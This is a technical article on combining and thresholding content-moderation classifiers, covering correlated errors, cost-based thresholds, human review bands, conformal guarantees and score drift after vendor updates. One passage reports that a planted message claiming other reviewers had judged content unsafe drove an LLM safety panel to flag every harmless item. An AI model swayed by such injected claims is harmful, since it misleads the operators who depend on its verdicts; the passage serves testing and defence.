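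Combining three classifiers whose errors are independent reduces misses from 25% to 1.6% and adds about two percentage points of false alarms. If the three always make the same mistakes, combining them adds no false alarms but catches no more harmful content, so the second and third are a waste of money.

Ulery and colleagues measured the dependence between scores by creating imaginary people, each with one person's face and another's fingerprint. Combining face and fingerprint scores worked almost equally well on real and imaginary people, so those scores are nearly independent. Combining scores from two fingers worked much better on imaginary people than on real ones, so those scores depend on each other.

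An operator can check whether two classifiers flag the same harmless texts more often than chance by pairing classifier A's score for each text with B's score for a different one. If each classifier flags 1% of the texts, at least one will flag about 2% of the shuffled pairs. If at least one flags only 1.3% of the real texts, both flag 0.7% of them, compared with the 0.01% expected by chance.

### Why classifiers make the same mistakes

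Many guard models are built from the same family of models. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3, BeaverDam and one of the two HarmBench classifiers are based on Meta's Llama models. Nvidia made Aegis-Guard by fine-tuning the original Llama Guard. Models trained on the same public datasets also learn the same labeling mistakes.

Classifiers from different vendors may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of language models on questions that both got wrong. On those questions, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so shared mistakes may become more common as classifiers improve.

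Even classifiers with nothing in common will tend to make errors on the same texts if some texts are harder than others. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) credits this result to Eckhardt and Lee, who studied independently written software. Suppose 2% of harmless texts are difficult, and each of three classifiers independently has a 50% chance of flagging a difficult text and never flags an easy one. Each classifier then has a false-alarm rate of 1%, but all three will wrongly flag the same text for 0.25% of harmless texts. That is 2,500 times the rate if their errors were statistically independent.

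Different classifiers can make the same errors, for example on texts that quote hate speech to condemn it. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), these texts were the hardest cases for the language models tested, and even the best model misclassified 93.75% of them. A vote among those models would misclassify most of them too.

### Measurements on combined models

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), seven safeguards together refused 60% of benign prompts. They would have refused 81% if their refusals had been independent and 39% if their refusals had overlapped completely.

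*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. At the same correlation, three classifiers would be equivalent to 1.7 independent votes. The task was not moderation, so the correlation between guard models may differ.

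Dependence can also change with the input. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six open-weight models voted on whether content was unsafe, and the majority wrongly flagged 43% of harmless items. When the prompt contained a message claiming that other reviewers had judged the item unsafe, the figure rose to 100%. An operator should therefore test a panel with the surrounding text it will receive in use.

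Some developers choose models because they differ from one another. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* describes a detector of harmful German tweets in which nine voters, built from five language models, decide by majority. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and Zhang (2026) found that mixed groups of weak models had better precision and fewer false alarms than groups of similar ones on several but not all of the model families they tested. They recommend their method for sorting content by risk, not as a complete safeguard.

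These studies mostly combine verdicts rather than scores, so they don't show how much it would help to combine several vendors' harm scores with logistic regression. The 8% to 33% gain NIST found from combining two matchers on the same images is reasonable only as a first guess.

### Identity has a true answer

Two fingerprints either come from the same finger or they don't, so when two matchers disagree, one of them is wrong. The labels are also very reliable. Ulery and colleagues found mix-ups, such as swapped fingers or another person's prints, for 33 (0.051%) of the 64,867 people with repeat records in NIST's data. Reviewers could confirm each case by looking at the images.

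Whether a comment is harmful depends on the policy. Aegis-Guard comes in a Defensive and a Permissive version, and when only the Defensive version flags a text, they may both be right. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave language models personas with different political views. On a hate speech dataset, at least one persona of the same model disagreed with the others on 41% to 48% of the texts. Personas with similar views agreed more often, so the disagreement was partly systematic.

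Averaging scores from more classifiers can reduce random errors, but it can't resolve differences in policy. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's endpoint treat slurs in positive sentences in opposite ways. Their average score for such a sentence is near 0.5, which suggests an uncertain case even though each score follows a clear rule.

Logistic regression can still work here because it is fitted to labels, and the operator can have people label the texts under its own policy. A site that bans all slurs would give Claude's scores more weight on sentences containing them, while a site that permits friendly uses would give more weight to OpenAI's. Weights may also need to differ by type of harm. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared models on posts from the social network Bluesky and found that none was best in every category.

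The same study found that models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Once a combined score reaches that level, an operator can't tell from ordinary labels whether adding another vendor makes it more accurate. Clearer written rules for the labelers may then help more than another classifier.

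## Setting one policy threshold across several classifiers

A common scale lets an operator apply one threshold to every classifier, but the operator still has to choose that threshold. They can do this by comparing how harmful false alarms and missed detections are, by setting a limit on false alarms, or by asking people to judge borderline examples.

### Weighing the costs of errors

Suppose a text has a probability p of being harmful. If C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The standard advice, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states in general form, is to take the action with the lower expected cost. Flagging is cheaper when

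p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't have to put a dollar value on either error. But the rule works only with calibrated probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that scores that merely rank items aren't enough.

At a 1% base rate, the odds of harm start at 1 to 99 and have to reach 1 to 20, so a text needs a likelihood ratio of 99/20, or 4.95. The last column shows the matching score on a classifier whose vendor calibrated it on data that was half harmful.

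| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold probability | Likelihood ratio needed at a 1% base rate | Score on the balanced scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 19.8 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 4.95 | 0.83 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 | 0.50 |

Site operators who leave such a classifier's threshold at 0.5 are treating a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm, probably without knowing it.

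The best threshold also depends on the base rate, the share of content that is actually harmful. *HateModerate* (2023) tested Perspective on examples written around Facebook's hate speech policies. For the first tier of policies, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the share of harmless examples flagged from 65% to 43% but raised the share of hateful examples missed from 35% to 62%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, then at these error rates 0.7 is the better threshold for a site where less than about 4% of content is hateful, and 0.5 is better for a site with more.

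The same arithmetic can rule out a classifier. *Safety-Flag* computes a moderator's cost from its two error rates, the base rate and the cost ratio. At a 1% base rate and a ratio of 20, all six general-purpose open-weight models in its main comparison would cost more than flagging nothing, while GPT-4.1 mini would cost about half as much as flagging nothing. The six would do better on live traffic, because some of the benchmark's harmless items are meant to provoke false alarms. The comparison also uses each model's yes-or-no verdict, and a threshold chosen for these costs could do better.

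### Fixing a budget of false alarms

Operators who can't agree on how to weigh missed harmful texts against false alarms can often agree on a limit for false alarms, such as flagging at most 1% of harmless texts. This limit is easy to explain, and operators need only harmless examples to set a threshold that meets it.

An operator who gives every classifier the same false-alarm budget is implicitly valuing misses differently on each. Suppose the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate falls at a likelihood ratio of 15 on one classifier and 45 on another. At a 1% base rate, the first threshold is right if a miss is 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second is right if a miss is 2.2 times as bad.

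Some operators have a budget of reviewers' time instead. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, gives the share of all content that reviewers would have to read:

share to review = recall × base rate / precision

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Hateful tweets made up 0.16% of the total in that study. To catch 80% of them (80% recall) at 5% precision, reviewers would have to read 2.6% of all tweets.

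### Having people judge borderline cases

Exam boards choose pass marks through standard-setting studies. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) defines the passing score as the lowest score at which an examinee is considered competent or is granted the license or place at stake. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* (Zieky and Perie, 2006) covers eight methods, including Angoff and bookmark.

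In the Angoff method, panelists picture a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The board averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark. The same method could work with the Berkeley hate speech scale, which has individual questions to judge, unlike a moderation API. Reviewers could picture a comment that only just breaks the site's rules and estimate how many raters would call it insulting, dehumanizing or violent. If their estimates average 80%, 45% and 15%, the sum is 1.40. If we treat the items as yes-or-no questions and use their published difficulties, a comment with that expected total has a hate score of about 0.44, which becomes the site's threshold.

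The bookmark method is easier to adapt. Exam panelists receive the questions in order of difficulty and mark the point beyond which a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly falls below a set level, often two-thirds. Moderators could instead read anchor texts in order of severity and mark the first one they would remove. Suppose seven moderators place their bookmarks at hate scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3. The average is 0.7, with a standard error of 0.12. Exam panels usually hold several rounds and see the consequences of their choices between rounds, so the site could tell its moderators how many comments a day each bookmark would remove.

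These panels decide what counts as harmful, but not how sure the site must be before it acts. A site could label every text above 0.7 as harmful, calibrate its classifiers to those labels, and then apply the cost rule.

In the contrasting-groups method, people sort examples into acceptable and unacceptable, and the threshold goes where the two groups' score distributions cross. If the two curves have equal areas, they cross at a likelihood ratio of 1. If 1% of texts are harmful, that threshold suits a site that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The same is true of the threshold chosen by Youden's J, a common machine learning rule that maximizes the gap between the share of harmful texts flagged and the share of harmless ones flagged. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) calls this threshold optimal, but it is optimal only for a site that weighs the two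 errors that way. The paper also tests a threshold low enough to miss nothing in its evaluation set, but such a threshold can still miss harmful texts later. By the rule of three, a test on 100 harmful texts with no misses still allows a true miss rate of up to 3%.

Panels can also pick the wrong reference group. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for medical AI, had physicians answer 285 cases and other physicians score the answers. Its cutoff is the physicians' average score, rounded to 10. Because humans did the scoring, the AI grader that would later apply the cutoff did not help set it. But an average describes typical physicians, not barely adequate ones, so many of the physicians' own answers would probably fail.

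### One policy on three classifiers

Suppose an operator uses three invented classifiers where 1% of texts are harmful, and considers missing a harmful text as bad as 20 false alarms. Under this policy, the operator should flag a text if its likelihood ratio is at least 4.95, whichever classifier scored it.

- **The balanced classifier** returns probabilities calibrated on half-harmful data. A likelihood ratio of 4.95 corresponds to 4.95/5.95, so its threshold is 0.83.
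- **The graded classifier** returns levels 0, 2, 4 and 6. Level 2 has a likelihood ratio of 3, which is too low, and level 4 has a ratio of 30. Its threshold is level 4.
- **The saturated classifier**, as in the earlier example of saturation, gives 80% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones a score of exactly 1. Nearly everything else scores 0. A score of 1 has a likelihood ratio of 16, so its threshold is 1, the only usable one.

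On a day with 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 are harmful, the results might be:

| Classifier | Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.83 | 2,970 (3%) | 270 (27%) | 8,370 |
| Graded | Level 4 | 1,089 (1.1%) | 500 (50%) | 11,089 |
| Saturated | 1 | 4,950 (5%) | 200 (20%) | 8,950 |

All three thresholds follow the same policy, and each gives the lowest loss possible on its classifier. But the saturated classifier wrongly flags more than four times as many texts as the graded one, which misses two and a half times as many harmful texts as the saturated one.

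Moving the thresholds can equalize the classifiers' false-alarm rates or their miss rates, but not both. If the operator raised the balanced classifier's threshold until its false-alarm rate matched the graded classifier's 1.1%, it might miss 42% of harmful texts, compared with the graded classifier's 50%. To bring the graded classifier's misses down to 27%, the operator would have to flag almost everything at level 2, which would raise false alarms to nearly 9%. Each classifier has a fixed set of trade-offs between the two errors, and a more accurate classifier misses less at every false-alarm rate. An operator who has promised users equal treatment across products must therefore choose which error to equalize or replace the weaker classifier.

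### Uncertainty around the threshold

The likelihood ratio of 4.95 depends on the base rate, which is an estimate. If the operator found 10 harmful texts in a random sample of 1,000, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Balanced | Graded | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48% | 10.4 | 0.91 | Level 4 | 1 |
| 1% | 4.95 | 0.83 | Level 4 | 1 |
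| 1.83% | 2.7 | 0.73 | Level 2 | 1 |

The balanced classifier's threshold shifts gradually, while the saturated classifier's doesn't move. The graded classifier's threshold drops to level 2 at the top of the interval, which would raise its false-alarm rate from 1.1% to 9.1%. Its likelihood ratios are uncertain too. If level 2's ratio of 3 came from a sample with 100 harmful texts, the true ratio could be from 2 to 4.2. The operator should label more texts before choosing between levels 2 and 4, since a small error in the base rate could change the false-alarm rate eightfold.

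### Sending doubtful cases to reviewers

Instead of forcing a decision near the threshold, an operator can set a review band, with a lower threshold below which it allows texts and an upper one above which it flags them automatically. People review the texts in between. If a review costs C_review and always gives the right answer, it is worth paying for when

C_review / C_miss < p < 1 − C_review / C_FA

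If a review is half as bad as a false alarm, the band in the example runs from 2.5% to 50%. Only the graded classifier's level 6, which has a likelihood ratio of 200, is above it.

| Classifier | Texts to review | What reviewers see | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | About 5,600 | Scores from 0.72 to 0.99 | 100 | 190 |
| Graded | 9,450 | Levels 2 and 4 | 99 | 260 |
| Saturated | 5,750 | Every score of 1 | 0 | 200 |

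The total cost falls by 10% to 23%, and the three classifiers' errors are much closer together. The classifiers still differ, mostly in workload. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the reduction would be smaller in practice.

Reviewers should see the texts whose automatic treatment has the highest expected loss, which are not necessarily the ones people disagree about most. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested this on public comments, counting a miss as 5 false alarms and a review as half of one. These weights put the removal threshold at 16.7%. Reviewing the comments closest to that threshold reduced the total loss, but reviewing those closest to 50% did no better than choosing at random. At 50%, removing a comment has an expected loss of half a false alarm, the same as a review, so reviewing it saves nothing. A site may still want people to judge satire or reclaimed slurs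 because the decision is contested, but it needs a different signal to find those texts.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a second model to predict when a language model's verdict is wrong, and send the riskiest verdicts to human reviewers. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so a review should be worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds 64%. But their formula counts the benefit of review twice, because it treats errors that get through as a cost and errors that reviewers catch as a gain. With these costs, the formula favors review once the chance of error exceeds 32%.

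An operator can also set the band from error budgets. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) allowed a hate speech classifier to pass at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flag at most 10% of others, then looked for the band that sent the fewest posts to review. They chose thresholds of 0.031 and 0.80. The upper threshold was the lowest value they tried, and it wrongly flagged only 7.3% of non-hateful posts in the data they used to choose it, so a lower value might have saved more reviews. When they rewrote the English test posts in a mix of Tamil and English, the share sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%. An operator that staffs its review team for one kind of traffic could quickly fall behind on another.

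For rare harms, human review may be the only practical way to use a low threshold. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and found that 0.29% were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of classifier scores, but only about 4.5% of the tweets in that group were hateful. This is just under the 4.8% threshold that applies when a miss is 20 times as harmful as a wrongful removal, so automatically removing the whole group would do slightly more harm than good. In a simulation where people reviewed the top-ranked tweets, Twitter's reported staffing would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

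### Guarantees from a finite sample

A threshold that misses 10% of harmful texts in a sample may miss more in use. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, adds a small safety margin without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. To limit the miss rate to α using n harmful texts, the operator picks the highest threshold at which

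(number missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 harmful texts and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss at most 19 of them, rather than 20, in case the next harmful text is also missed.

The limit holds on average over many repetitions of the exercise, but in nearly half of them the chosen threshold's true miss rate would be above 10%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the limit can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper limit on an error rate, which allows only 12 misses in 200.

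*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to guardrails that return only "block" or "allow". These guardrails give no score to put a threshold on, so the method varies the model's instructions and keeps the prompt that allows the most harmless requests while provably staying under the miss limit. Trying more prompts makes it more likely that one passes the test by luck, so the test has to be stricter. With 20 candidates, each could miss at most 8 of the 200 texts and still pass.

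The same approach can limit false alarms. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) applies it to the Detoxify classifier on multilingual Wikipedia comments. With false alarms limited to 10%, the classifier caught 70% of toxic comments.

Operators need to check which rate a guarantee covers. *CORA* (2026), a method for AI agents that operate phones, limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and allowed. If fewer than 1% of proposed actions are harmful, the agent can meet a 1% limit without blocking anything. A limit on the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that are allowed, would not have this problem.

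All these guarantees assume that the sample and future texts come from the same stream, so that any order of them would be equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability. It fails if trolls learn to avoid the classifier, or if the operator moves the threshold to another product. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, carried thresholds from one dataset to another on tasks such as answering questions, and the error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard cases, where the model's overall error rate was already above the limit. Kotte also gives the minimum share of items that a system must leave undecided in such cases:

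minimum share = (error rate − limit) / (1 − limit)

If a classifier's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time and the operator wants at most 5% errors among automatic decisions, the operator must send at least 5.3% of texts to reviewers, no matter how good the statistical method is.

### Thresholds for each category, and who should set them

In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether to be stricter about sexual content involving minors than about violence, after OpenAI flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. Separate thresholds make sense because both costs and base rates differ between categories. But a stricter policy doesn't always mean a lower threshold:

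| Category | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Base rate | Threshold probability | Score on the balanced scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 5 | 2% | 16.7% | 0.91 |
| Threats of violence | 100 | 0.05% | 1% | 0.95 |

The site in this example considers missing a threat 20 times as bad, but it needs a higher score to flag one because threats are 40 times rarer. Setting the threat threshold at 0.5 to show zero tolerance would treat one missed threat as being as bad as about 2,000 false alarms.

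A reply in the forum thread points out that OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds behind its flags. A customer who relies on the flags therefore accepts OpenAI's judgment about how to weigh missed harm against false alarms without being able to see it. Engineers inside the company shouldn't make that judgment alone either. Yadav calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant".

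The company should also count harm to users, not only its own losses. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an undetected error from the customers who would leave because of it. That can be measured, but it leaves out harm to users who receive threats and stay, or who lose a post and have nowhere else to go. Fines can skew the company's costs further. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover for failing to deal with illegal content, which gives a platform a strong reason to avoid misses even when it loses little from wrongly removing posts.

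The team responsible for the content policy should therefore choose the cost ratio and the borderline examples, after hearing from users affected by false alarms and by misses. Engineers can then work out each classifier's threshold and report the resulting errors of both kinds. If those are unacceptable, the policy team can change the ratio, pay for more reviewers or ask for a better classifier.

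## How a common scale decays when models and content change

A common scale is accurate only for the models, content and judgments that the operator used to build it. Drift, a change over time in what a score means, can start with any of them. Each kind of change does different damage:

| Cause | Calibration curve | False-alarm threshold | Link to another classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | Gives the wrong probabilities | Flags a different share of harmless texts | Converts scores that the vendor no longer produces |
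| The mix of content changes | Is too high or too low if the base rate has changed | Stays right only if the harmless texts are like the old ones | Stays right only if both classifiers react alike to the new content |
| People's judgment of harm changes | Gives the wrong probabilities, though no score has changed | Has a different false-alarm rate, because different texts count as harmless | Stays the same if computed from all texts, but carries over a threshold that fits the old judgment |

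A change of judgment is the easiest to overlook, because every score stays the same. On the earlier site with 10,000 comments a day, the classifier flags 346 comments, of which 196 are harmless. Suppose the site tightens its rules so that half of those 196 now count as harmful. The false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 1%, and the share of correct flags rises from 43% to 72%. (In practice, some unflagged comments would become harmful too, which would raise the miss rate.)

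Vendors also change what they judge harmful. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that its moderation policies would prioritize "intellectual freedom" (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*). If a vendor retrains its classifier under a new policy, the effect on a customer whose own rules haven't changed is the same as a change of model.

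### Perspective's scores in 2020 and 2023

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest measurement of a model change in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023, they used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. The dataset's creators had scored the sentences with Perspective by September 2020 and had picked 25,000 from each quarter of the score range.

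| Perspective score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

These counts allow a rough equipercentile link between the two versions. A quarter of the sentences scored at least 0.75 in 2020, and a quarter scored at least 0.50 in 2023, so the old 0.75 corresponds to the new 0.50. A site that kept its threshold at 0.75 would have flagged about a fifth as many of these sentences in 2023 as in 2020.

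The dataset also splits each sentence into a prompt and a continuation, so that researchers can have language models complete the prompts and measure how toxic the completions are. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts stopped being toxic by this measure, and 232 became toxic.

The drop on ordinary traffic was probably smaller. The sentences were chosen by their 2020 scores, so the top quarter contained many that Perspective had scored too high. A later version without those errors would score those sentences lower even if it were no more lenient overall.

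Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The score for a prompt containing a compound swear word rose from 0.11 to 0.89. But these changes reversed the ranking of the three prompts, so no rescaling that preserves order could convert the old scores into the new ones.

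The update affected some categories more than others. Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.189 for threat, 0.097 for toxicity and 0.046 for flirtation. A site that used several of Perspective's scores would have needed a new link for each.

They then rescored the saved outputs of 37 language models from HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old. One of its measures is the share of a model's outputs that Perspective scores as toxic. The results changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. The result for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is the least toxic. One Microsoft model dropped two places although its result stayed the same. The models' results were so close that small changes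 in Perspective's scores could reorder them.

Mixing old and new scores can also make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published toxicity score of 33.2%. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later and got 23.6%. A researcher who compared a new method's fresh scores with the published figure could have claimed a gain of nearly ten points that came only from Perspective's update. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the change, and Google had told users it could not notify them of every update.

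### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) said that the new model's scores better represented the probability of a policy violation and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". OpenAI's current guide is more cautious and warns that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

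The two statements are compatible because scores can become more consistent and still shift enough to require a new threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the promise yet, because no successor to the September 2024 model has appeared. In June 2026, OpenAI still described that model as the one behind its Moderation API.

Upgrading a classifier can change a site's decisions even when the old and new models are both perfectly calibrated. Suppose the old model gives 100 comments a score of 0.5, and half of them are harmful. A better model might give 50 of those comments, 45 of them harmful, a score of 0.9 and the other 50, 5 of them harmful, a score of 0.1. A site with a threshold of 0.8 would flag none of the comments with the old model and 50 with the new one.

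### What a dated snapshot protects against

Customers can avoid unplanned upgrades by requesting a dated version of a model, called a snapshot. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists the snapshot "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" and the name "omni-moderation-latest", which may point to a new model in future. Both names currently lead to the same model. A site that relies on fixed thresholds should use the dated name so that it can test a new model before switching.

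Evidence suggests that OpenAI keeps its moderation models fixed between releases. Dai and colleagues sent the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages to the moderation endpoint every week, and its results stayed constant between public updates. An older moderation model also gave the same outputs in 2025 as another team had recorded in July 2024. But Wikipedia articles rarely break moderation rules, so the weekly test could miss changes in scores near a typical threshold.

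Other hosts may be less reliable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for general-purpose language models every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected models with open weights. A host can alter such a model's behavior by compressing it or changing the software that runs it, so the model may not be stable even though anyone can download its weights. Two hosts declined to give details of suspected changes, and one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

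The study didn't cover guard models, but the same hosting practices could affect them. An operator that runs an open guard model on its own computers avoids this risk. Unannounced changes also cause problems for auditors. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one in use.

A snapshot doesn't prevent drift from new content or new judgments, and the vendor can still retire it. For example, OpenAI's *text-moderation-stable* page now marks the snapshot behind that model name as deprecated, and access to the company's text-moderation models ended in October 2025. A snapshot gives a site time to prepare for a new version, but the site will have to relink eventually.

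The direction of the next shift is hard to predict from the last one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared old and new versions of language models that grade essays. Strictness changed in all five comparisons, but the size and direction of the change varied, even within one model family. Agreement with human graders rose from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next, then fell with the following version. An operator that uses a general-purpose model as its classifier should expect similarly inconsistent shifts, and should measure a new version before correcting for it.

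### The closure of Perspective API

The extreme case is Perspective's closure on December 31, 2026, when users will lose the whole scale at once. After that, nobody outside Google will be able to score new comments with Perspective or check old scores. Perspective API offers no direct migration support, and it stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026.

Existing users still have time to collect the data for a link. A site whose quota allows one request a second could score over two million comments in the last 26 days of December, and a link needs only a few thousand. The site should save:

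- the text of each comment with its score, since a score without its text is much harder to link
- all the attributes it might need later, such as threat and insult, as well as toxicity
- the date, the language setting, and whether the score covers the whole comment or one passage
- its current thresholds and its moderators' decisions on the same comments
- the new vendor's scores for these comments, with the model version

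Hartmann and colleagues also recommend recording the query date, which has to substitute for the missing version number. Perspective can return scores for both a whole comment and the passages within it. RealToxicityPrompts used the score for the whole comment, while HELM used the score for the first passage, so their results were not comparable even before the model changed.

These records will let a site link any future classifier to Perspective as it was in December 2026, but they won't show how Perspective would have scored the slang of 2028. The site should therefore use the linked threshold as a starting point and replace it with one based on its own labels. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Google to release the models, the annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions. With the models, users could maintain the scale themselves.

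### Monitoring a classifier with frozen anchors

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores change, the benchmark should rescore every earlier model. An operator can do much the same with its anchor texts:

1. Freeze a set of anchors, and save their scores with the date, model version and any prompt.
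2. Rescore them on a schedule, such as weekly, and after every announced update.
3. Test whether the scores have shifted by more than their normal variation.
4. If they have, find out whether all the anchors moved or only some kinds.
5. Relink the scales that moved, and check the new thresholds on live content.

The test is simple if the classifier always returns the same score for the same text, because any difference means something has changed. Hosted language models often return slightly different numbers for identical requests, partly because the servers process each request together with other customers' requests. When scores vary this way, the operator needs to score each anchor several times. OpenAI's free tier allows 5,000 moderation requests a day, enough to score 500 anchors ten times.

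An operator could adapt the permutation test that Chauvin and colleagues used. Suppose it has ten scores for each anchor from January and ten from March. It averages each anchor's scores for each month, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and averages these differences over all anchors. It then repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time randomly splitting each anchor's twenty scores into two groups of ten. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these random splits give a difference as large as the real one, the classifier has almost certainly changed.

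A test that is run often needs a low false alarm rate. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, an operator has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. If the chance per test is 0.1%, the yearly chance falls to about 5%. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses a test that accumulates evidence from one check to the next, so the operator can look at the results at any time.

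A shift in the total may come from one group of texts. Suppose a bilingual publisher rescores 1,000 anchors after an update:

| Anchors | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| 800 in English | 240 | 238 |
| 200 in German | 60 | 32 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 270 |

The publisher should relink only the German scores. If it instead lowered its threshold for all comments until the classifier flagged 300 anchors again, it would flag too many English comments and probably still too few German ones. If anchors moved in both directions, as in Perspective's update, people should read the ones that moved most, because the publisher wouldn't want to restore some old scores, such as that of the Indonesian football club.

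Relinking after a model change takes little work if the operator has saved its texts, labels and old scores. It only has to score the saved texts with the new model, even if the vendor has withdrawn the old one. The labels remain valid, so the operator can use them with the new scores to refit the calibration curve or the false-alarm threshold without paying for more labels. If it combines several classifiers' scores, it should also refit the weights.

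### Changes that frozen anchors can't reveal

A score depends on the text and the model. The anchors' texts never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the model or the system that runs it. Changes in the site's content don't affect the anchors' scores.

An operator can detect some changes in content by checking whether the scores of live comments shift while those of the anchors stay steady. But an overall measure can miss the changes that matter most. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested a monitoring system on older and newer comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The system's overall drift alarm did not go off, even though the rate of identity attacks rose by 3.25 percentage points and the measured risk of missing toxic comments also rose. Separate monitors for identity attacks did detect the change, so operators should track each harm category separately.

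Some changes don't show up in any score. If trolls invent a slur that the classifier scores at 0.05, the anchors and the live scores may both look normal. Only people who read recent comments, including unflagged ones, can find the problem.

This requires many labels when harm is rare. On the site with 10,000 comments a day, about 0.5% of unflagged comments are harmful. If a new slur doubled that share to 1%, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged comments would contain about 10 harmful ones instead of 5, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of 4,000 would contain about 40 instead of 20, which is much less likely to be chance. User reports may reveal the slur sooner, but they are too selective to measure how common it is.

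If fresh labels no longer match the calibration curve, the operator should have people rate some of the old anchors again. If the new ratings differ from the old ones, people's judgment has changed, and the operator needs to relabel its texts but not rescore them. If the ratings are the same, new content is the more likely cause, and the operator needs labels for that content.

### How errors grow over repeated links

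A site that relinks after every update builds a chain of links from its original scale to the current one. If each link has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent, the standard error after five links is

√5 × 0.02 ≈ 0.045

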